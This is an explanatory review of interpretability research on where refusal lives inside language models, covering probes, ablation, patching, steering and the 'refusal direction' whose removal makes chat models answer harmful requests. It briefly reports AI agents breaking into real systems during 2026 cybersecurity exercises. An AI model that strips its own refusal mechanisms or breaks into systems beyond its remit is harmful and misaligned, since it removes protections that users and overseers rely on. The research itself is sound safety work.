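# Where safety behaviour is located inside AI models, and what that means for robustness

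## What does it mean for safety behaviour to have a location?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. When companies turn these networks into chat assistants, they train them to decline requests that could cause harm, such as requests for instructions to build a bomb. Declining a request because the model treats it as harmful is called refusal. Researchers have studied the internal workings of refusal more closely than those of any other safety behaviour.

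Researchers have proposed different sources of safety behaviour inside the network: a single direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, a few dozen neurons, the last quarter of the layers, and the moment just before the reply begins. Some of this is real disagreement, but much of it arises because "where" can mean several things in a neural network. Telling these meanings apart requires knowing the network's parts.

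### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens it to an information highway, since each layer reads from it and adds to it rather than replacing it.

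Every layer has two parts, which act in turn. Attention heads move information between token positions. At each position a head computes how much to take from that position and from each earlier one, mixes what it finds there, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each position separately. If x is the stream at one position as it enters a layer, then

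x′ = x + attention output

x (next layer) = x′ + MLP output

Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything that heads and MLPs have written so far (see the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. The additive structure makes a search for locations feasible, because researchers can split the sum into its terms and examine what each component added. The terms are not independent, however, because what a late MLP adds depends on what earlier heads wrote.

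An MLP consists of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the stream and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. It works at a single position and cannot compare one word with another, and from this Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, conclude that safety-related activity in neurons must come from reworking signals already present in the stream. (Usage varies: some authors mean by "neuron" the scalar unit, others a row or column of a weight matrix, so counts of "safety neurons" from different papers may not be comparable.)

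A single neuron usually doesn't represent a single concept. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. A leading explanation is superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store far more concepts than it has neurons, although the concepts interfere with each other somewhat. A concept such as refusal may then correspond to a direction, which is a particular mixture of many neurons, rather than to a single neuron.

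Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are the same for every request. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes one input. A change to the weights affects all later conversations, whereas a change to the activations lasts for one run.

The weights come from two phases of training. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which predicts text. Post-training, which includes safety training, then turns the base model into an assistant. A chat assistant receives each request inside a template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal at the template tokens that follow the request, where the model has processed the whole request but has not yet begun its answer.

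### How images and speech get in

Many assistants also accept images or speech. A common way to build one is to attach an encoder and a projector to a finished language model. The encoder turns the image or sound into vectors, and the projector maps those vectors into the space the language model uses for its tokens. The language model, now called the language backbone, processes the converted input alongside any typed words. Speech systems follow this plan with variations. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) compares a system that sends the speech encoder's output through a two-layer projector into a 28-layer backbone with another, Qwen2.5-Omni, that passes the encoder's output to its backbone without a compressing projector.

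Systems of this type mostly inherit their refusals from the backbone. One reason is that developers do little safety training on unsafe images and videos, because these are much harder to collect than unsafe text (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026, *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*).

Natively multimodal models instead handle several media as part of their core design. In *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, An, Lu and colleagues (2026) call the attach-afterwards method late fusion and distinguish two native alternatives. In mid-fusion, separate encoders feed a joint backbone, often at its intermediate layers. In early fusion, there are no separate encoders, and text, images and sound all become tokens in one shared space from the outset.

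Researchers use these labels differently. An and colleagues classify Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model with its own vision encoder, as mid-fusion. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), which defines early fusion by when vision enters training, lists the same model as early fusion. Neither definition specifies whether safety training included pictures and sound or only text, which matters most for refusal.

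### Five meanings of "where"

A researcher may look for safety behaviour in the weights by finding which heads or neurons make the model refuse less when disabled. The number found can differ sharply between text and images within one model. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) confirmed between 48 and 130 safety neurons per model for text, and between 0 and 9 for images.

How deep in a model safety behaviour appears to lie depends on what one measures. *Tripwire* (2026) reports that safety neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 lie mostly in layers 15 to 21, with almost none in the early layers. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, locate safety behaviour later. They scored how strongly the stream favours refusal words over compliance words as the next token, then measured how much more each component raises that score for harmful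 requests than for harmless ones. Across 18 pairs of models before and after post-training, the final quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23 per cent of the MLPs' positive contribution before post-training and 64 per cent after it. Both results can hold, since the middle layers may prepare a signal that later layers turn into words.

Safety behaviour can also be located in a direction in activation space. Arditi and colleagues found a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Removing this direction lowers refusal, and adding it raises refusal. A direction differs from a component because many heads and MLPs in many layers can write along the same direction.

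Refusal can be located by token position, meaning where it arises in the sequence of text. Weng and colleagues studied six Qwen models that can reason in writing before they answer. They found that the MLPs contributed little towards refusal words during the reasoning but a great deal at the position just before the first word of the answer. Token position is easy to confuse with depth in the network, because researchers use "shallow" alignment to mean safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, whichever layers it affects.

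Finally, a location can depend on the form in which a request arrives. D'Incà and colleagues found that image inputs can produce activations that align with the refusal direction derived from text, whether the image is safe or unsafe. The direction is still present, but it doesn't separate safe images from unsafe ones as well as it separates safe and unsafe text.

A behaviour can be concentrated in one of these senses and spread out in another. The refusal direction is a clear example. In each of 13 chat models, it occupies a single dimension of activation space, but Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal by removing that dimension at every layer and every token position. Such a broad intervention shows that the direction matters somewhere in the model, but not at which layer or which weights produce it. (When they instead added the vector at only one layer, though still at all token positions,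 the models began to refuse harmless requests.) Barez and colleagues caution that even though one vector can steer refusal, models may also represent refusal in other ways that have not been identified.

### From request to refusal

A model needs at least four steps to get from a harmful request to a refusal. It has to encode the request, so that its activations represent what the user is asking for. It has to recognise the request as harmful, which here means only that harmful and harmless requests produce distinguishable activations. That recognition has to shift the computation towards refusing, a step called the "decision" for short. Finally, the model has to put the decision into words.

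A model may give the same harmful answer whether it fails to recognise a harmful request or recognises it but fails to refuse. Behavioural benchmarks count these answers, but as Weng and colleagues point out, the count does not show which failure occurred.

In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) show that models with similar refusal rates can fail for different reasons. They gave nine models 2,902 harmful requests, spoken aloud over short first-person videos, and recorded whether each model refused. Separately, they asked the models what the user intended and what harm might follow. VITA-1.5 gave unsafe answers to 74 per cent of the requests and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to 77 per cent. But Qwen2.5-Omni-7B recognised the danger and answered anyway in 33 per cent of all cases, compared with 9 per cent for VITA-1.5. Most of VITA-1.5's failures began before it could assess the harm. It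 identified the action the user had in mind only a third of the time, so it often missed what the request was about. A smaller Qwen model had more trouble recognising harm, identifying the action in 75 per cent of cases and the harm in 37 per cent. Even a refusal doesn't necessarily show that a model recognised the harm, since VITA-1.5 usually refused without being able to state what was wrong.

This test relies on what a model says when asked, but a model may register a danger without describing it. Studies of activations look for the same gap in the model's internal states. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) translated a medical model's internal states into words, token by token. A safety concern appeared while the model was still processing the request in 11 of the 14 cases it went on to refuse, and in none of 20 harmless ones. It also appeared in the six harmful requests that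 the model answered. These samples are small, but *SafeDepth* (2026) reports a similar gap in a larger set of 200 harmful prompts, 62 of which already registered as dangerous at layer 20 and still led to a harmful answer.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, go further and argue that harmfulness and refusal have different directions in activation space. On their account, a model may over-refuse, or decline a harmless request, because it wrongly registers the request as harmful or because it refuses despite registering it as harmless.

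The last two links are the hardest to tell apart, partly because of how researchers measure refusal. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and used a second classifier to check whether the content was harmful. The second check is necessary because a model can produce refusal phrases and still do the task. In one *SafeDepth* experiment, researchers copied the internal state from a harmful request into the processing of a harmless one, and the model opened with a refusal-like preface but then did the harmless task. In an online discussion of their paper, Zhao and colleagues leave open whether models represent the idea of declining to answer at all, or only produce refusal tokens.

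### Stakes and scope

The location of a safeguard affects its robustness in two ways. First, if a safeguard depends on one part of a model, changes to that part can weaken it, even when nobody intends to. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* reports that further training on harmless speech or text weakened the refusal signal in the late layers of Qwen2.5-Omni. Second, a safeguard can act only on inputs that reach it in a form that triggers it. If refusal sits in a backbone that learned it from typed English, a harmful request in a photograph, a recording or another language will trigger refusal only if the backbone represents it similarly enough to the typed version.

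Most of the evidence concerns one narrow situation, in which a model either answers or refuses a single request. It comes mainly from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that outsiders can examine and alter them, and mostly from models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The serious incidents of 2026 were different. In the four that Anthropic assessed that September, AI agents broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises, in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

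## How do researchers find where a behaviour is located?

Researchers use a handful of experimental methods to find where refusal is located in a model. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides these methods into two groups. Observation-based methods record what happens inside a network without changing it, while intervention-based methods change part of the network or its input and measure the effect. Observation can show that a model's activations contain information about harm, but only intervention can show that the model uses this information when it refuses.

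### Probing

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To look for harmfulness, researchers run the model on harmful and harmless requests, save the activations at one layer and token position, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe is also highly accurate on new requests, the activations at that point contain enough information to separate the groups. Barez and colleagues recount that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to catalogue what language models encode, from sentence length to grammatical categories.

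High accuracy may reflect the probe rather than the model, because a sufficiently flexible classifier can work out for itself anything that the input determines. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave words arbitrary labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising them, and trained the same kind of probe on those. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, states the resulting measure:

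selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95 per cent on the real task and 90 per cent on arbitrary labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Linear probes, which can draw only a flat boundary between two groups, tend to be more selective than complex ones.

Studies of refusal need a further control, because their harmful and harmless requests often come from different collections. Arditi and colleagues took the harmful requests from four safety datasets and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. Such collections can differ in vocabulary, length and style as well as in harm, and a probe can exploit any of these differences. *Excess Separability* (2026) addresses the same problem in using probes to detect whether a model saw test questions during training. It also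 builds the strongest possible classifier from the surface differences alone, and counts a probe's accuracy only if the probe beats that classifier. A probe's failure to detect a property is weak evidence too, since it shows only that a linear probe could not read the property at that point in the model.

Sometimes a probe can't show where a behaviour is located because it is accurate at every layer. In Chameleon-7B, which handles both text and images, this was true of a probe with access to the full activation, according to *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026). Interventions in the same model, however, had their largest effect at layer 5.

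A model may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations, and assuming that it does is the most common error. Later components use only some of what is in the residual stream, and a readable signal may be a by-product of another computation. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model uses a property by erasing it from the activations and checking whether the model gets worse at its main task.

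Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran such a test where they knew the right answer in advance. They trained tiny two-layer models on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimate of the nesting depth correlated with the true depth at about 0.67, yet erasing the depth signal from the stream did not lower accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on widely spaced pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. The models may still use the depth signal, however, because further interventions suggested that it helps determine where attention goes.

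A map of probe accuracy can miss places that affect a model's behaviour and highlight others that don't. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined an image model that counts objects. Some activations in its middle layers affected the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. Some in its final layers held a readable count but no longer affected the answer.

Inspecting a probe doesn't reliably show which features affect a model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into simpler features and removed different sets of them from the model. Removing the features most closely aligned with the probe rarely changed the model's behaviour. Removing features chosen for both their alignment and how active they were changed it in 17.6 per cent of cases, nearly three times as often.

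### Ablation

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a particular component. Researchers disable a neuron, an attention head or a layer and check whether the behaviour persists. If the model refuses less often, refusal depended on that component under the conditions of the test.

The result depends heavily on what replaces the component's output. Replacing it with zero can mislead, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Suppose a neuron outputs about 10 on every request, harmful or harmless, and later layers rely on that constant. Zeroing the neuron gives those layers input they never receive in normal use, and refusal may collapse even though the neuron carried no information about harm. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs, which keeps the constant and removes only what varies between requests. The neuron then correctly appears irrelevant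 to refusal. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation only slightly more principled than zeroing. They generally prefer to substitute activations from another real input, which tends to disturb the model less.

Researchers can also ablate a direction instead of a component. To find a candidate, they usually take the difference in means:

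r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Here each mean is an average activation at the same layer and token position. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length 1 that points the same way. Directional ablation then subtracts from an activation h whatever part of it lies along r̂:

h′ = h − (h·r̂)r̂

The dot product h·r̂ multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results.

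In a toy model with three dimensions, let the harmful mean be (4, 1, 2) and the harmless mean (1, 1, −2). Then r = (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8). For a request with activation h = (5, 2, 5), the component along r̂ is 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Subtracting 7r̂ = (4.2, 0, 5.6) leaves h′ = (0.8, 2, −0.6), whose component along r̂ is zero. The second entry stays the same because the two means do not differ there.

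The choice between zero and an average also matters here. In the toy model, the harmful mean has a component of 4 along r̂ and the harmless mean has a component of −1. Directional ablation sets the component to 0, which is typical of neither group. Setting it to the harmless mean's value of −1 would give (0.2, 2, −1.4).

Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute one candidate vector for every layer and every template token after the request. They then chose among the candidates by testing their effects on a separate set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Because one of so many candidates could do well by chance, they reported results on requests that were in neither set.

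Any large enough disturbance can stop a model from refusing, for example by making it produce gibberish. Researchers therefore repeat the ablation with a random direction, or with the same number of random neurons from the same layers. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the refusal direction, so removing it leaves the refusal signal nearly intact. If refusal still falls by a similar amount, the original result reflects general damage to the model. A stricter control also matches the size of the change, because removing a random direction usually changes the activations only slightly. In the bracket models, removing the part of the stream that encoded the distance between brackets did almost no harm, while removing an equally large random part did substantial harm, which showed that the distance signal mattered little.

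### Self-repair

An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because other components may take over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much the layer's own output raised the score of the predicted word, and how far that score fell when they ablated the layer. They expected the drop to be at least as large as the increase, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller.

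This happened because later layers compensated. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these two responses together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical beast that regrows lost heads. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused this kind of compensation.

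If the rest of a network makes up for 70 per cent of an ablated component's contribution, a component that contributes 10 units to a score appears to contribute 3. If two heads can each produce a refusal alone, ablating them one at a time may make both look unimportant. Ablating suspected backups together helps, as does measuring how later layers respond. McGrath and colleagues warn that a network may best withstand the loss of its more important components.

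Some compensation happens even in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven open model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The effect appears during pretraining and is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. A signal found in one layer's output may therefore be gone one layer later.

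### Steering

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to test whether this is enough to produce a behaviour. In the toy model, adding r to the harmless mean (1, 1, −2) gives the harmful mean (4, 1, 2). If adding such a vector to a real model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, the vector is sufficient to cause refusal in that setting. It may not be necessary, because the model may have other ways of reaching a refusal.

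The basic control for steering is a random vector of the same length, along with a check that the model still writes coherently. Patrawala and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective steering required up to ten times a feature's highest natural value. They suggest that the next layer may be cancelling weaker steering, but they did not test this explanation on steering itself. Steering at such high values can also create a state the model would never reach unaided, and the result is then weak evidence of how the model normally works.

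Successful steering also doesn't show what a vector represents. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Gemma 7B, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Either a vector for "refuse" or one for "this is harmful" could have produced that reply.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces activations from one run of a model with those from another. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "How do I shoot a portrait?" and "How do I shoot a neighbour?". They run the model on the first prompt and save its activations. Then they run it on the second, replace one component's activations with the saved ones, and see how the output changes. Repeating this for each component shows which ones make the model respond differently to the two prompts.

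Researchers control for unrelated features by matching the prompts. Both examples are English questions with the same grammar, so patching identifies components that respond to the change of target rather than those that handle English or questions. The results hold only for the kind of contrast the researchers chose. If a pair differs in length or topic as well as in harm, patching will also identify components that track length or topic.

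Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of copying matters. Suppose the behaviour to be explained is a model's refusal of a harmful prompt. Copying activations from the harmless run into the harmful run, which they call noising, shows which components are necessary to maintain the refusal. Copying from the harmful run into the harmless run, which they call denoising, shows which components are sufficient to restore it.

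The two tests can give different results. Suppose a model refuses if either head A or head B signals danger. Noising A alone changes nothing, because B still triggers the refusal, but denoising either head restores the refusal. If the model instead refuses only when both heads signal danger, noising either head stops the refusal, and denoising just one doesn't restore it. A study that patches in only one direction can therefore miss part of the mechanism.

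Researchers can also mistake a place the signal passes through for the place where it arises. A late component's output depends on every earlier layer, so copying that output copies their results too. Tracing the signal layer by layer helps distinguish the two. In the bracket models, Sharma and colleagues restored none of the correct behaviour by patching just before the second layer's attention step, and all of it by patching just after. These small models retrieved the matching bracket at that step.

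### Does the best place to intervene reveal the location?

For some years, researchers assumed that locating a piece of knowledge in a model would show them where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

Researchers have used causal tracing, a form of patching, to locate facts inside a model. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers at a time. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

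They also used an editing method called ROME to overwrite each fact by changing the weights of a single MLP. Edits were generally no more successful where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Average editing scores were above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last.

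Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one layer may override information that accumulates in others. On their reading, tracing can still correctly identify where a model carries a fact without showing where a change would be most effective. They tested short English statements of fact in fairly small models, so the result does not settle whether the same is true of refusal.

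*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) questions whether successful interventions are evidence of where a behaviour is located. It re-examines an experiment that had located truthfulness in 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads. The original researchers had picked the heads with the most accurate probes and steered the model there. Wang and Veitch first compared these heads with random sets of 16, using the same simple steering vectors. The chosen heads worked much better, which looked like strong evidence that truthfulness was located in them.

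Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. The chosen heads now did about as well as fine-tuning for truthfulness that wasn't restricted to particular heads, but random heads often did just as well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five matched the unrestricted fine-tuning, and none of the five had a high probe score. The first comparison may have favoured the chosen heads because the probes and the steering vectors came from the same activations, so a head with a poor probe also received a poor vector.

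This result covers one behaviour in one 7-billion-parameter model, and a trained edit has more freedom to create a behaviour than a plain difference in means. But it shows that a random control is fair only if the random parts receive an equally good intervention. It also means that successful steering at layer 14 does not imply that the behaviour is located there, unless the same effort fails at other layers.

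### Pruning and transplanting weights

The methods described so far mostly change activations, but researchers can also look for refusal in the weights. In pruning studies, they identify weights that seem to matter for refusal but not for ordinary tasks, set them to zero, and measure how refusal and ordinary performance change. Arditi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wei and colleagues in which removing selected neurons and other weight components weakened safety while preserving the model's usefulness. As with ablation, researchers need to compare the results with those from removing an equal number of random weights from the same layers, and to test the model's general ability. Pruning can also cause general damage, as ablation can, and backup components can hide a removed component's role by taking over its function.

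Transplanting compares an aligned model with an unaligned one, usually the base model it was trained from. The two share their pretraining, so any difference between them comes from post-training. Researchers copy the weights of one part, such as a layer or a set of heads, from the aligned model into the unaligned one. If the unaligned model starts to refuse, that part is sufficient for refusal in combination with the unaligned model's other weights. Researchers can also copy the unaligned version of the part into the aligned model to test whether the aligned version is necessary.

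Post-training teaches more than safety, however. A base model may fail to refuse because it hasn't learned to respond as an assistant, and a transplant that only teaches it to do so could be mistaken for one that transfers refusal. Comparing the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests helps to distinguish the two. A transplant that has no effect is weak evidence that the part isn't involved in refusal, because the part may rely on signals that other layers learned to produce during the same training. A random transplant of equal size is again the natural comparison.

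### Scoring refusal

All the intervention methods depend on a measure of whether the model refused. Researchers mainly use three.

Keyword matching looks only for stock phrases. It takes little compute and works well for formulaic refusals. A judge model reads the whole reply and classifies it. Arditi and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, an open model from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe. A judge of this type measures harmful content rather than refusal, and it sometimes misclassifies replies.

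The first-token margin doesn't require a full reply. Before choosing a word, the model gives each possible token a raw score, or logit. The margin is the score of typical refusal openings minus the score of typical compliant ones:

margin = score(refusal openings) − score(compliant openings)

The three measures can disagree about the same reply to a harmful request:

| Reply | Keyword match | First-token margin | Judge of harm |
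|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and nothing more | Refusal | Refusal | Safe |
| Apology, then a harmful answer | Refusal | Refusal | Unsafe |
| Refusal in unusual words | No refusal | Depends on the first word | Safe |
| Incoherent text | No refusal | Unreliable | Usually safe |
| Harmful answer | No refusal | Compliance | Unsafe |

If an ablation reduced a model to gibberish, keyword matching would therefore show a complete loss of refusal, while the judge's ratings would show no loss of safety.

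The choice of measure can also change which components seem important. Suppose a head adds 2 to the margin, and the model chooses only between a refusal opening and a compliant one. If the margin was −5, the probability of a refusal opening rises from 0.7 to 4.7 per cent. If it was −1, the probability rises from 27 to 73 per cent. If the model always picks the likelier opening, a keyword count would show no effect in the first case and a complete reversal in the second. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the difference in raw scores for exploratory work because it detects partial contributions from individual components. Yes-or-no measures suit a final check on whether the behaviour itself has changed.

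The margin can also mislead, because damage to a model tends to even out its scores. This shrinks a strong preference for refusing even if the damaged part had nothing to do with harm. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the separate scores as well as the margin, to see whether compliant openings became more likely or refusals only became less likely.

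## Is refusal controlled by a single direction in the model's activations?

Arditi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal in all 13 chat models they tested. Other researchers have since found several directions that control refusal in the same model, and different directions for different reasons to refuse. Most of these findings are compatible, because changing one direction can control refusal even if several mechanisms produce it.

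### The founding experiment

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed candidate vectors by the difference in means and kept the one whose removal most reduced refusal. Adding the vector also had to make the model more likely than not to open with a refusal on harmless requests, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction that close to the output might simply represent the "I" in "I cannot", and removing it would then block the wording of a refusal rather than its cause.

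The chosen vectors were tested on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories such as fraud, malware and disinformation. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusal. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a refusal phrase fell from 95 to 1 per cent, and the share that Llama Guard 2 judged safe fell from 97 to 15 per cent. Some replies were safe without being refusals. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an altered Llama-3 70B explained that it is round.

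Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests, but the effect was stronger in some models than others. On the 32 harmless requests that helped to select the vector, adding it gave Gemma 7B average log-odds of 6.9 of starting with a refusal, compared with only 0.1 for Llama-3 70B. Log-odds of 0 mean even odds.

The models otherwise kept most of their abilities. Across five tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, removing the direction lowered scores by less than 1 per cent on average, although Qwen 7B dropped from 48.1 to 41.8 on school mathematics problems. But the removal affected more than refusals. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, all 13 scores fell, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unaltered Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the altered model suggested motives for a cover-up.

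With the refusal direction removed, Llama-3 8B could still write "I cannot provide instructions" when asked to repeat the sentence, so the removal had not simply stopped it from producing refusal phrases. When asked which of five requests it should reject, it picked the same three as before, though its reasons no longer made sense.

Arditi and colleagues also looked for the direction in four base models. Activations already aligned with it on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. Post-training therefore seems to have linked refusal to a distinction the models had already learned.

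### What "mediated by" means

The paper's title states that refusal "is mediated by a single direction". A mediator lies on the path between a cause and its effect, in this case between a harmful request and a refusal. The experiments support the claim in this sense, because removing the direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

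Arditi and colleagues described their result as an existence proof and thought there were probably better ways to extract the direction. They acknowledged that the result doesn't show that this is the only direction that can control refusal, or that the direction represents refusal rather than harm.

The claim also may not cover every kind of refusal. Llama 2 comes with a default system prompt, a set of instructions to avoid harmful content that is placed before the conversation. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 80 per cent of 159 test requests without this prompt, but to only 23 per cent with it. The model may therefore also be able to refuse by following instructions. The same prompt made little difference to Qwen models with the direction removed, so its wording alone does not explain the result.

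Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, studied refusal on instruction more directly by telling Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Removing directions derived from harmful requests did little to stop these refusals. They then derived up to five directions from examples of the models refusing and answering the same harmless questions. Removing these was ineffective in Llama and made Qwen's replies less coherent. For ordinary safety refusals, by contrast, one direction was enough, and adding more brought little improvement. Arditi and colleagues' result is therefore best read as a claim about refusals that harmful content triggers.

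### Cones of refusal directions

Wang and colleagues also found that different extraction methods produced distinct directions that controlled safety refusals about equally well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, had already searched for whole regions of such directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They started with random vectors instead of averaging activations, and optimised each vector so that removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left answers to harmless requests unchanged. These vectors caused about 40 per cent less damage on TruthfulQA than the difference in means, so part of the damage in the original experiment probably came from an imprecise vector.

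The regions they found are cones. A cone contains every direction you can make by adding non-negative multiples of a set of basis directions. A one-dimensional cone is a single direction, and a two-dimensional cone is the wedge between two directions.

A toy model shows how a whole cone of directions can control refusal. Suppose activations have three entries and the model refuses whenever they add up to more than 4. A typical harmless request gives (1, 1, 0), a total of 2, and a typical harmful one gives (3, 3, 0), a total of 6. The difference in means is (2, 2, 0), and removing that direction from the harmful activation leaves (0, 0, 0), so the model answers. Removing only the first entry's direction leaves (0, 3, 0), a total of 3, so the model still answers. It also answers after removing only the second entry's direction, or any mixture of the two in positive amounts. Adding 4 units along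 any of these directions makes the model refuse the harmless request.

Removing a mixture with a negative amount may not stop the model from refusing. For example, the direction (0.6, −0.8, 0) raises the first entry and lowers the second. Removing it from the harmful activation leaves a total of 5.88, so the model still refuses.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested their cones by sampling 256 directions from each. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model, but control weakened as they added dimensions because more of the sampled directions had little effect. This happened faster in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four. The figure of five therefore reflects how far the search succeeded, not the number of separate mechanisms.

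### Are the directions independent?

Directions at right angles can still affect each other. Removing one does not immediately change the activation's component along the other, but a later layer may read the first direction and write along the second. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means weakened the difference-in-means signal in later layers, and that removing the difference in means likewise weakened the signal along the other direction.

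They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer examined. They found several directions that were independent, in this sense, of the difference in means and of each other. Removing any of them reduced refusal far more than removing a random vector did, though directions found later tended to have a smaller effect. In Gemma 2 2B, each additional independent direction they removed reduced refusal further, and removing four or more reduced it more than removing the difference in means did. Combining difference-in-means vectors from several layers brought no such gain.

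This is the strongest evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, but it has weaknesses. The researchers optimised every direction towards the same target replies, generated with the difference-in-means vector, and compared the results with unoptimised random directions. Wang and Veitch's work on truthfulness showed that a search can find an effective edit in parts of a model that seem unrelated to the behaviour. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this concern by showing that changes to the input text could suppress one of the independent directions without direct intervention on the model.

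*SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) also reports that removing several related directions suppressed refusal more than removing a single one. However, this may be because the single direction was poorly chosen. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) adds that even if a model represents refusal in many dimensions, removing refusal does not necessarily require removing many directions.

### Different reasons to refuse

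Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. The categories included hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as human. For each category, they computed the difference in mean activations between 32 requests that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

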